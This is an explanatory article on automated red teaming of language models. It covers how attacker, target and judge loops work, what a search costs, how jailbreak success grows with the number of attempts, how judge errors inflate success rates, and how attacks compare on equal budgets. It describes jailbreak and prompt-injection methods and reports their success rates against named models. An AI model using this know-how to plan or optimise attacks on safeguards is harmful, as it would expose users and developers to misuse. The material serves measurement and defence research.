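# Automated red teaming on a limited budget: how fast failures are found and how many

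## What does an automated red-teamer do, and what does it spend?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before other people do. Developers of large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to look for inputs that make a model misbehave. Human testers can write these inputs by hand, but an automated red-teamer, usually a language model itself, writes and tries them in large numbers. The main reason to automate is to save labour. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the company's own automated red-teamer, human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they yield too few attacks, with too little variety, to train a more robust model. Some automated searches find failures within a few dozen attempts and then find few more, while others start slowly but find more in the end, so which search does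 better can depend on how many attempts a lab can pay for.

Much of this work is a search for jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a jailbreak attack as a transformation that turns a plainly harmful request into a different prompt with the same aim, for instance by adding a suffix or re-encoding the text. Prompt injection targets AI agents, which are models that read files and web pages and act through software tools. Someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. In OpenAI's test scenarios, the planted text might be in a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

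### The loop

A search involves a target (the model or system under test), an attacker that writes the inputs, and a judge that decides whether a response counts as a failure. A success for the attacker and a failure of the target are the same event.

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) give the loop as a short algorithm in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. The attacker submits an input. The target runs on it and leaves a record of replies, tool calls and changes to its environment. The judge reads the record and returns 1 for a failure or 0 for none. If the judge returns 1, the search stops and the program returns the input that caused the failure. If it returns 0, a critic works out what blocked the attempt, a proposer turns that diagnosis into a new input, and the test environment goes back to its starting state so that the new input meets the same conditions.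 If K attempts produce no failure, the program moves to the next task. An attempt on a chatbot usually uses one response from the target, but an attempt on an agent may use many, since each step of its task needs a new one.

The judge can be a person, a language model, a trained classifier or a fixed rule. Kang and colleagues used one that inspects the final state of a simulated workplace, so an agent that only talks about doing harm does not count. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge is often an imperfect stand-in for the criterion the tester has in mind. Its mistakes also waste money during the search. A false 1 ends the search on an input that did not work, and after a false 0 the attacker makes more calls on a task it has already solved.

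How an automated red-teamer diagnoses a failed attempt and rewrites the attack makes a large difference to its success rate. Kang and colleagues kept the underlying model the same and varied which session diagnosed the failure and which rewrote the attack. With a separate critic and a separate attacker, the attack success rate (here the share of tasks on which the search achieved its malicious goal) was 57.3%. It rose to 63.2% when the target's own session diagnosed the failure, since that session still held the instructions, observations and reasoning behind the response. It fell to 46.2% when the same session also wrote the next attack. Refusals then rose from 13.9% of tasks to 47.8%, and even in a setting with few refusals the new attacks worked less often. Using the target's session only for diagnosis worked best, but each diagnosis requires one more generation from the target.

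Some searches don't revise their attacks and only choose what order to try them in. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the program tries attacks from a fixed library of 30 known ones until one works, with a limit of five per request in the main tests. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, simply trying the attacks in order of their past success rate succeeded on 36% of requests at the first attempt and 77% within five.

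When the attacker is being trained, the loop runs in batches. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), each round sends the target K candidate attacks for each of G goals, or G × K attacks in total, then scores the responses and adjusts the attacker.

### Four families of attacker

Fixed templates are ready-made text that the tester wraps around a request. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested three sets of five to eight templates each. Once the tester has used every template in a set, there is nothing more to try.

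Repeated random variation changes the request in a new random way on each attempt. Best-of-N is the standard example. The method needs no attacker model and can continue until the budget runs out.

Rewriting attackers, such as PAIR and TAP, are language models that read the target's refusal and write another attempt based on it. Their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) don't change, so anything learned from one request is lost by the next unless the program stores it.

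Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights by rewarding successful attacks, so the attacker begins later searches with better guesses. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, against a group of defending models that were learning to resist at the same time.

### What a search spends

The easiest resource to count is the target call, one response that the target generates during a test. He and colleagues use it as their common measure because every attack has to query the target, whereas only some use an attacker model. Outsiders can count calls to a commercial model even when its developer keeps the computation behind them secret. They also face rate limits, and a run of hostile queries may get their account suspended. A lab that tests its own model doesn't risk suspension, but it still has to pay for running the model.

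Attacker calls, the generations that the attacker model makes, are counted separately from target calls. In tests by He and colleagues, the rewriting method ReNeLLM averaged only 3.9 target calls per request, partly because it reworked a prompt, sometimes repeatedly, before sending anything to the target. PAIR made far fewer attacker calls but more target calls. None of the attacks driven by a language model kept both counts low.

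Judge calls can outnumber target calls. *AutoRISE* (2026) sends every response to three judge models from different developers and counts a success when at least two agree, so 1,000 target calls require 3,000 judge calls.

Training the attacker can use more resources than all of these. OpenAI trained GPT-Red at the scale of some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker on a much smaller scale, for 3,200 steps, and its success rate against the small open model Qwen3-8B rose from about 22% to 68%. Training also uses target calls. The attacker in *Red-TTT* (2026) adapts afresh to each test behaviour over 15 rounds of eight candidates, or 120 target calls, so a hundred behaviours would take up to 12,000.

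Then people have to read the results. OpenAI says a key step after its own campaigns is to determine whether the examples violate existing policies or show a need for new ones. This work grows more with the number of different failures than with the number of calls, and extra processors do little to speed it up.

Time before a launch is also limited. Random variations of an attack can run in parallel, but a search that revises the attack after each response has to wait for that response. If one run of an agent takes 30 seconds, 1,000 runs in sequence take a little over eight hours and 20,000 take almost seven days. One way to avoid the deadline is to keep testing between launches. OpenAI describes the UK AI Security Institute's red teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing collaboration, separate from any individual launch.

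Some researchers add up the arithmetic operations of the attacker, target and judge to get a single figure for the resources used. He et al. object that two runs with equal totals can query the target very different numbers of times. Also, only the target's responses are direct evidence about the target. A better attacker may need fewer of them, but more attacker calls can't replace them entirely. Money saved on judges also can't make up for a week lost before launch.

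An automated red-teamer can somewhat reduce its use of the target by testing attacks on a substitute first. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) first tries its attacks on a small open model, samples five responses to each, and keeps only the attacks that succeed all five times. In most cases these also work on the intended target. The saving depends on how alike the two models are, and the screening discards any attack that would have worked only on the target. GPT-Red similarly practised on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

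### Three results a lab may want

A lab may want to find a first failure quickly, because a single failure shows that a safeguard can break and may be reason enough to delay a release. The natural measure is the number of target calls before the first failure.

To repair the model, the lab needs many distinct failures, so it needs a rule for when two failures count as different. Hu and colleagues use one rule for wording and another for meaning. They count a successful prompt as unique only if its bigram similarity (roughly, the overlap in adjacent word pairs) with every earlier success is below one third. They then group the successful prompts by topic and count the groups, since differently worded prompts may all ask for much the same thing.

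Estimating how often failures occur requires a different kind of test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists minimum conditions that include a large enough sample and test inputs that represent what the model will meet in use. Kaur also argues that a harm rate depends on more than the model, because changing the attack procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's figures, for example, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases on one set of prompt-injection scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users' agents fall for injections.

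A search that does well on one of these aims can do badly on another. Hu and colleagues note that relying on a single very effective strategy easily raises the success rate but reduces the variety of what the search finds. Prompts that no real user would type can also raise the success rate, but they make the search less realistic. Hu and colleagues suggest that a lab might favour coverage of many policy categories when it wants to discover risks, diversity when it is collecting material for safety training, and resemblance to real prompts when it wants a realistic violation rate for a live product.

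If the stopping rule ends each task at the first success, the loop finds at most one failure per task, even if many others are close by. A random sample of ordinary traffic works well for estimating failure rates but is a slow way to find failures. If one input in 10,000 causes a failure, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Very strong attackers can be useless for telling a safe model from an unsafe one. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both. It would find a first failure almost immediately in either model.

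### Searches X and Y

Suppose a lab has two searches, X and Y, and counts distinct failures under the same rule for both. The numbers are invented.

| Search | Distinct failures by 1,000 target calls | Distinct failures by 20,000 target calls | Calls per new failure, first 1,000 | Calls per new failure, next 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 35 | 33 | 3,800 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 100 | 271 |

X is the better choice for a lab limited to 1,000 calls, because it finds three times as many failures as Y. With 20,000 calls, Y is better, finding 80 failures to X's 35. A short trial would mislead a lab with the larger budget, because X slows down only after the first 1,000 calls. The four counts are not enough to determine where between these budgets the two searches draw level. If both found failures at an even pace after the first 1,000 calls, it would happen at about 6,850 calls, or sooner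 if Y found most of its failures early in that period.

This comparison counts only target calls. Suppose Y also makes ten attacker calls for every target call, X makes none, and the lab can pay for 50,000 attacker calls. Y then has to stop after 5,000 target calls, even though the lab could afford 20,000. At the same even pace, Y will have found about 25 failures by then, fewer than X's 31. Limited review time can also favor X. If the staff can examine only 30 failures before launch, X finds that many after 1,000 calls, and most of Y's longer list has to wait.

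Neither search measures the model's failure rate. X's 30 failures in 1,000 calls do not imply a 3% failure rate, because the count leaves out repeats and X picked inputs that seemed likely to cause failures.

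## How does the success rate grow with the number of attempts?

The invented searches X and Y found fewer new failures per call as their budgets grew. Real searches slow down too, and simple probability explains much of this slowdown. The usual measure is the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of test requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

### From one request to many

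Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with the same chance p, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the request breaks within N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt at a single request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, so it falls exponentially.

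Some requests in a test set are much harder to break than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on 50 requests and a 0.1% chance on another 50. The average chance is about 5%. If every request had that average, more than 99 of the 100 would break within 100 attempts each. In the mixed set only about 55 do, including practically all of the easy half and about five of the hard half. Growth slows because the easy requests break first, so the remaining ones are increasingly those that were hard from the start.

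To get a formula for the whole curve, one has to assume how p varies across requests. The common choice is a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), so α controls how many requests have a p near zero, and β how many have a p near one. The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only adds N to the second exponent, so the integral has an exact solution:

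1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. As N grows, the second fraction approaches N^(−α), which gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The share of requests still unbroken follows a power law, so doubling the number of attempts multiplies it by 2^(−α), however many attempts came before. If α is 1, each doubling halves the unbroken share. If α is 0.1, each doubling cuts it by only 7%, because a small α means many requests have almost no chance of breaking on any one attempt.

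The Beta distribution also shows how quickly the remaining requests get harder. For requests that have survived N attempts, the average chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + N). With α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, the values from one of the real attacks discussed below, that chance is 15% on the first attempt, 0.36% after 100 failures and 0.037% after 1,000.

The power law doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law at large N exactly when the density of p follows one near zero, so there is no power law without enough very hard requests. They use this to explain why Meta's small model Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data. Every request succeeded at least once within the budget, and the success rate rose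 faster than any power law would predict.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to report a power law for jailbreaks. It took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. With altered copies, it gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, so the first 100 attempts succeeded on more requests than the next 9,900 added. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate reached 89%. Both models are now two years old, but the shape of the curve has held up.

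Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR@N) was close to a·N^(−b) for many models and for text, image and audio inputs. When the success rate is near 100%, −log(ASR@N) is almost the same as the unbroken share, so their curve agrees with the Beta formula there, with b corresponding to α. They had no theory for the curve, but a fit to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

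### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

The Beta formula makes it possible to forecast from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. They tested it on the same 159 HarmBench requests with three attackers:

- text augmentation, which is the random variation of Best-of-N
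- ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that it adds to a request
- Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request using various strategies

The targets were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial one from OpenAI. The two judges that scored the responses were HarmBench's own trained classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written grading instructions. For each of the 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them a reliable value of ASR@1000. They then tried to predict that value using only 100 of those attempts per request, drawn at random. They repeated the draw five times.

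A request with no successes in a small sample may still succeed within 1,000 attempts. If its chance of success per attempt, p, is one in 1,000, it has a 90% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts but a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000. A naive forecast uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^1000, so it wrongly treats such requests as unbreakable.

SABER uses the counts for all the requests together. It finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, which gives an estimate of how many requests with zero successes are merely hard. It then starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and extends it:

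ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Because this version starts from a measured point, the constant with the gamma functions cancels and only α is needed. Across the 12 combinations its mean error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the naive estimate. These are the results under the HarmBench classifier:

| Attacker | Target | Fitted α | True ASR@1000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
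|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.44 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Text augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

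α depends on the target as well as the attacker. ADV-LLM had an α of 1.44 against the Llama target, a close relative of the model it learned to write its suffixes against, but 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini. A different judge or set of requests would also change α, so a value fitted in one test can't be carried over to another.

The differences in α are large enough to change which attack looks better as the number of attempts grows. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than text augmentation, with fitted success rates of about 27% and 15%. By 15 attempts text augmentation was ahead, and at 1,000 it led by 17 percentage points.

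SABER also works from very small samples in some cases. With 10 attempts per request, it predicted that Jailbreak-R1 would break 93.05% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini within 50 attempts. The true figure was 93.3%, and the naive estimate was 70.57%. Predicting how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate is harder, because the curve is nearly flat at high success rates and a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to reach 95%. In the three cases they report, they predicted 466 attempts when the true number was 484, 382 when it was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

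In discussing how many attempts a target success rate requires, Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that risk grows rapidly when α is small and more slowly when it is large. Their formulas and the table above imply the opposite. Their introduction also gives the mean error as 1.25 points. The correct figure is 1.66, which appears in the abstract and the results table and matches the average of the table's 12 individual errors.

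### A worked example: attackers A and B

Suppose a lab makes ten attempts per request with each of two attackers. Attacker A breaks 60% of the requests and has a fitted α of 0.1. Attacker B breaks only 30%, but its α is 0.6. The numbers are invented. With ten attempts as the measured point, the formula becomes

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@10) · (10/N)^α

| Attempts per request | Attacker A | Attacker B |
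|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 31 | 64% | 64% |
| 100 | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 99% |

The curves cross where 0.4 · (10/N)^0.1 equals 0.7 · (10/N)^0.6. This simplifies to (N/10)^0.5 = 1.75, so N is about 31. A is the better choice with fewer attempts than that, and B with more. B needs about 810 attempts per request to break 95% of the requests. A would need more than ten billion, so in practice it will never reach 95%.

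The forecast for A depends heavily on its α, which is difficult to measure from ten attempts. If the true value were 0.2 instead of 0.1, A would reach 84% at 1,000 attempts instead of 75%. B would still overtake A, but at about 41 attempts instead of 31. The ranking at large N is therefore more reliable than the predicted percentages, at least when the two values of α are far apart.

### Are the attempts independent?

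All of this assumes that attempts are independent and have the same p. Random variation fits the assumption well, and so does a trained attacker that writes each prompt without seeing the earlier replies. Rewriting attackers such as PAIR don't fit it, because p may rise as the attacker learns what blocked it, or fall if the attacker is stuck on a bad idea. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts with a Beta distribution much as SABER does, explicitly excludes adaptive jailbreaks for this reason. A complete run of a rewriting attacker can be treated as a single attempt, provided every run starts without information from earlier runs. N then counts runs, and each run may use dozens of calls to the target model.

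Even in Best-of-N, attempts are partly dependent if the tester samples several responses to the same altered prompt. Some alterations work much better than others, and all responses to one alteration share its chance of success. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had already worked once again, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, modelled the randomness of alterations and of responses separately, with N alterations and M responses to each. While M is small, an extra response helps about as much as an extra alteration. Beyond that, extra responses help less, because they add little when an alteration hardly ever works. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models tested, the fitted values put this point at about eight responses per alteration. A report of "1,000 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the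 number of different prompts.

### Requests that never break

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of breaking, so ASR@N must eventually reach 100%. A real system might block some requests every time, for example with a filter that doesn't depend on the model's random choices. Feng and colleagues offer an extension for this case. If a share π of the requests can never break, the curve becomes

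ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α))

and it levels off at 1 − π. With π at 10%, no budget gets the attacker beyond 90%.

π is hard to estimate. A request with a p of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so a test of that length can rarely distinguish it from a request that can never break. The difference is much easier to detect with 10,000 attempts, which give the first request a 63% chance of breaking.

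The available data suggest that a single Beta distribution is often adequate, but not always. It passed Feng and colleagues' fit check in nine of their 12 combinations. In the other three, the fit was borderline or too many requests had a success rate near 0% or 100%. Forecasts for two of those three were still within 2.3 points, but the third, text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini under the second judge, had the study's largest error, at 6 points. The fit failed more clearly in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), where some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others never succeeded in 100 draws, so the researchers had to add a separate group of requests with p equal to zero.

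Testing more requests can't fully determine how the success rate grows beyond the number of attempts made on each request. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per request determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. These moments are the average of p, the average of its square and so on, and they are enough to calculate the success rate at any budget up to n. Beyond n, distributions that produce exactly the same test results can have different success rates, even with an unlimited number of requests. In one of their examples, two distributions give identical results at 64 attempts per request. At larger budgets, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls as 1/(N+1) under one distribution and eventually falls exponentially under the other.

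Singh and Singh measured how much this matters in practice, using published data with 10,000 attempts per item. The items were mathematics and programming problems, so a success is a correct answer, but the statistics are the same. From 16 attempts per problem, they calculated the highest and lowest possible shares of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The two differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts, the range sometimes shrank to almost nothing. A smooth curve can also miss a few hard items. In a set of 127 school mathematics problems, one had a success rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. After Singh and Singh smoothed the observed rates, a Beta forecast understated the share left unsolved by a factor of at least 85.

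SABER's forecasts can still be right despite their proof, but the proof means that the accuracy comes partly from the assumed shape, which the first 100 attempts can support but not confirm. SABER's record is good evidence for the attacks and models in that study, up to 1,000 attempts, but weaker evidence for a new kind of attack or a much larger budget.

Biroli tested a larger budget, with 10,000 alterations of each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. Most of these alterations were random noise in the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outsider using a commercial service couldn't add. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, whereas a power law requires it to stay fixed. Biroli's own statistical model, which replaces the Beta distribution across requests with one that has fewer extremely hard cases, predicted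 the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta fit was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one of the tested models and nearly 2 on the other.

How much this error matters depends on the question. If only 1% of requests remain unbroken, a twofold error in that share changes the success rate by at most one percentage point, but it doubles or halves the estimated number of requests that will still hold. The direction of the error also varies. A rising exponent makes forecasts of the success rate too low, which is the direction of Hughes and colleagues' errors on the weakest models and of most of SABER's remaining errors. A few nearly unbreakable requests make the forecasts too high.

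### Judge errors accumulate

A judge that makes a mistake on 1% of harmless responses sounds accurate. But a search that counts a request as broken after a single flagged response gives the judge a new chance to be wrong at every attempt. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

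This is the same formula as for real successes, with f in place of p. If f is 1%, a request that never truly breaks has a 39% chance of being counted as broken after 50 attempts and a 63% chance after 100, and it is virtually certain to be counted as broken after 1,000. To keep the risk below 5%, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,000 harmless responses over 100 attempts, or about one in 20,000 over 1,000 attempts.

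Nguyen and colleagues show the effect with an older open model, Llama 2 7B. They sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no attack applied. With one attempt per request, the success rate was zero under all three judges. After 100 attempts per request, the share of requests with a success was 100% under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One researcher read the responses and informally put the figure at roughly 42%. By that estimate, repetition alone got the model to comply with a good part of the requests, but more than half of the increase under the refusal-phrase judge came from false positives.

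In a larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. Another automated judge had already flagged all the responses, so the sample contained many difficult cases. The result therefore describes accuracy on the responses that determine a reported success rate, not on ordinary refusals. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

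However, the judge's errors explain only part of the measured gain from repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) examined the cases most likely to be false positives, in which the judge had flagged only one of many responses to a request. About 54% of those flags were correct. After a correction for false positives, sampling many responses still did far better than sampling one, partly because most successful runs contained several harmful responses.

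The measured success rate can follow a smooth curve even when the judge makes many errors, because false successes also accumulate regularly. Biroli's model predicted the results well under each judge it was tried with. But when people checked a sample of responses without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. A forecast that accurately predicts the judge's verdicts can therefore still be badly wrong about harm.

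Checking flagged responses by hand removes false successes, but the measured success rate can then be too low. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response, and some of their curves seemed to level off at large N. They traced this to searches that had stopped at a false positive. When a reviewer rejected the response, the request counted as unbroken even though the attacker still had attempts left. A lab that reviews by hand should therefore restart the search whenever a reviewer overturns a success.

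Another remedy, recommended in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is to collect several flagged responses for each request before counting it as broken. If one flag in four is correct and the mistakes are independent, a single flag gives a 25% chance that the request really broke, and ten flags give 94%. The gain is smaller when a judge keeps making the same mistake on the same request. The audit found requests that nearly all the judges got wrong, so using several judges doesn't reliably prevent this. Collecting more flags also uses more target calls, because the search has to continue after its first apparent success.

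## Which attack looks best when all get the same budget?

Jailbreak papers usually report a single success rate for each attack, and these rates often come from very different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions about which attack works better, or which system is safer, are drawn from rates that can't be meaningfully compared. Since success rises with the number of attempts, a weak attack can easily score higher than a strong one if it gets more attempts.

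### One judge, unequal budgets

The eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested had very different budgets. DeepInception, a fixed template that turns the request into fiction, got one response per request. PAIR got up to nine, from three series of up to three prompts in which each prompt revises the one before. Another rewriting attack got up to 25, from five series of five. GCG, which uses the target's internal gradients to search for a suffix, ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, but then needed only one final response. Counting only final responses would give GCG the same budget as DeepInception, although GCG's search covered as many as 128,000 candidates.

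Attacks tested on the same requests with the same judge can still have unequal budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into runnable code, then tested them all on the same requests with the same judge. The code seems faithful, since its success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. But each attack kept the default settings from its own paper, so the budgets were unequal.

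Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, Nguyen and colleagues found that the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of 50 requests and DeepInception on 32%. They then allowed each attack five responses per request. DeepInception, which previously had one response to its prompt, rose to 66%, while rewriting, cut from five streams to one, fell to 16%.

Nguyen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result. The new protocol changed the number of streams as well as the number of responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The rewriting attack also did more work for the same number of responses, because it makes extra calls to revise and check its prompts. They didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary, and they don't claim that the results are statistically significant or that one attack is better in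 general.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of streams mattered a lot. If one stream had a 16% chance of success on every request, five independent streams would succeed on about 58% of requests, close to the original 64%. The same calculation for DeepInception, with a 32% chance per response, predicts 85% after five responses. The actual figure was 66%, which would happen if some requests are much harder than others.

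### Eleven attacks with 100 target calls each

The Fair-ASR protocol, designed by He and colleagues, compares attacks on an equal budget. Each attack may make up to 100 target calls per request and stops at its first success. Every response from the target counts as a call, including refusals, blocked replies, responses during the attack's warm-up, and each response in a batch. The protocol counts attacker calls separately.

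They tested three sets of fixed templates, the random-variation method Best-of-N, and seven attacks driven by a language model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. When an attack needed an attacker model, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

The table gives average success rates across the five targets, in percent, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. It omits the templates, which run out after five to eight calls.

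| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 60.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 54.4 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
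| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 39.8 |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but the order below it changes. PAIR is last after one call, third after five and sixth after 100. TAP, which grows a tree of rewritten prompts and drops the weak branches, starts ahead of Best-of-N and ends behind it. The same happened on Llama-3.1-8B with 200 HarmBench requests, where TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100.

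The final gap of 4.5 points is only nine requests. He and colleagues recalculated the curves on 2,000 random resamples of the requests. The curves kept their overall shapes, but the confidence intervals of some attacks overlapped at individual budgets. Resampling also can't show whether a new run or another judge would give the same result. The judge matters especially for Best-of-N, which had many false positives in the audit described earlier. Part of its late lead over TAP may therefore come from judge errors.

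Which attack does better also depends on the target model, so an average across targets is of little use to a lab that tests one model. With 100 calls on HarmBench, Best-of-N succeeded on 71.0% of requests against gpt-oss-120b and TAP on only 22.5%. Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0% and Best-of-N on 54.5%.

Fixed templates did best at the smallest budgets. One template from the CodeAttack set, which disguises a request as a programming task, succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B on the first call. PAIR and Best-of-N didn't reach that rate within ten calls. Templates work less well on newer models. All eight CodeAttack templates together succeeded on 82% of JailbreakBench requests on gpt-oss-120b, but only 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the newer models, He and colleagues used a different judge, but the success rate on gpt-oss-120b was still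 76% with that judge, so most of the drop comes from the target models.

### Average target calls and attacker calls

He and colleagues also report average target calls (ATC). A request that breaks at call b counts as b, a request that never breaks counts as the full budget B, and ATC is the mean over all requests. It can be read off the budget curve:

ATC = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed over b from 0 to B − 1, with ASR@0 = 0

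ATC is the area above the curve, so very different curves can have the same value. Suppose an attack breaks half the requests on the first call and no more after that. With a budget of 100 calls, its ATC is (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5. A second attack that breaks every request, at times spread evenly between the first call and the hundredth, also has an ATC of 50.5. The first attack is far better for a budget of ten calls, and the second is far better for a budget of 100.

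ReNeLLM had the lowest ATC, but its repeated rewriting takes many attacker calls. Whenever a filter classifies a rewritten prompt as no longer harmful, the attacker model rewrites it again, up to ten times. To break 60% of JailbreakBench requests on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but averaged 17.5 attacker calls, while PAIR needed 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 attacker calls. To break 90%, ReNeLLM needed four target calls and averaged 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and averaged 20.0 attacker calls.

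Which of these is cheaper depends on the attacker and target models. Extra calls to a small attacker cost little when the target is a large commercial model, but those calls can cost more than they save when the two models are about the same size.

He and colleagues then built ReCode, an attack that drops the filter and combines a single rewrite with random variation and a template. Within 20 target calls, ReCode succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5, using an average of 7.19 attacker calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 31%, using 26.0. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode succeeded on only 46% of requests with the template and 57% without it.

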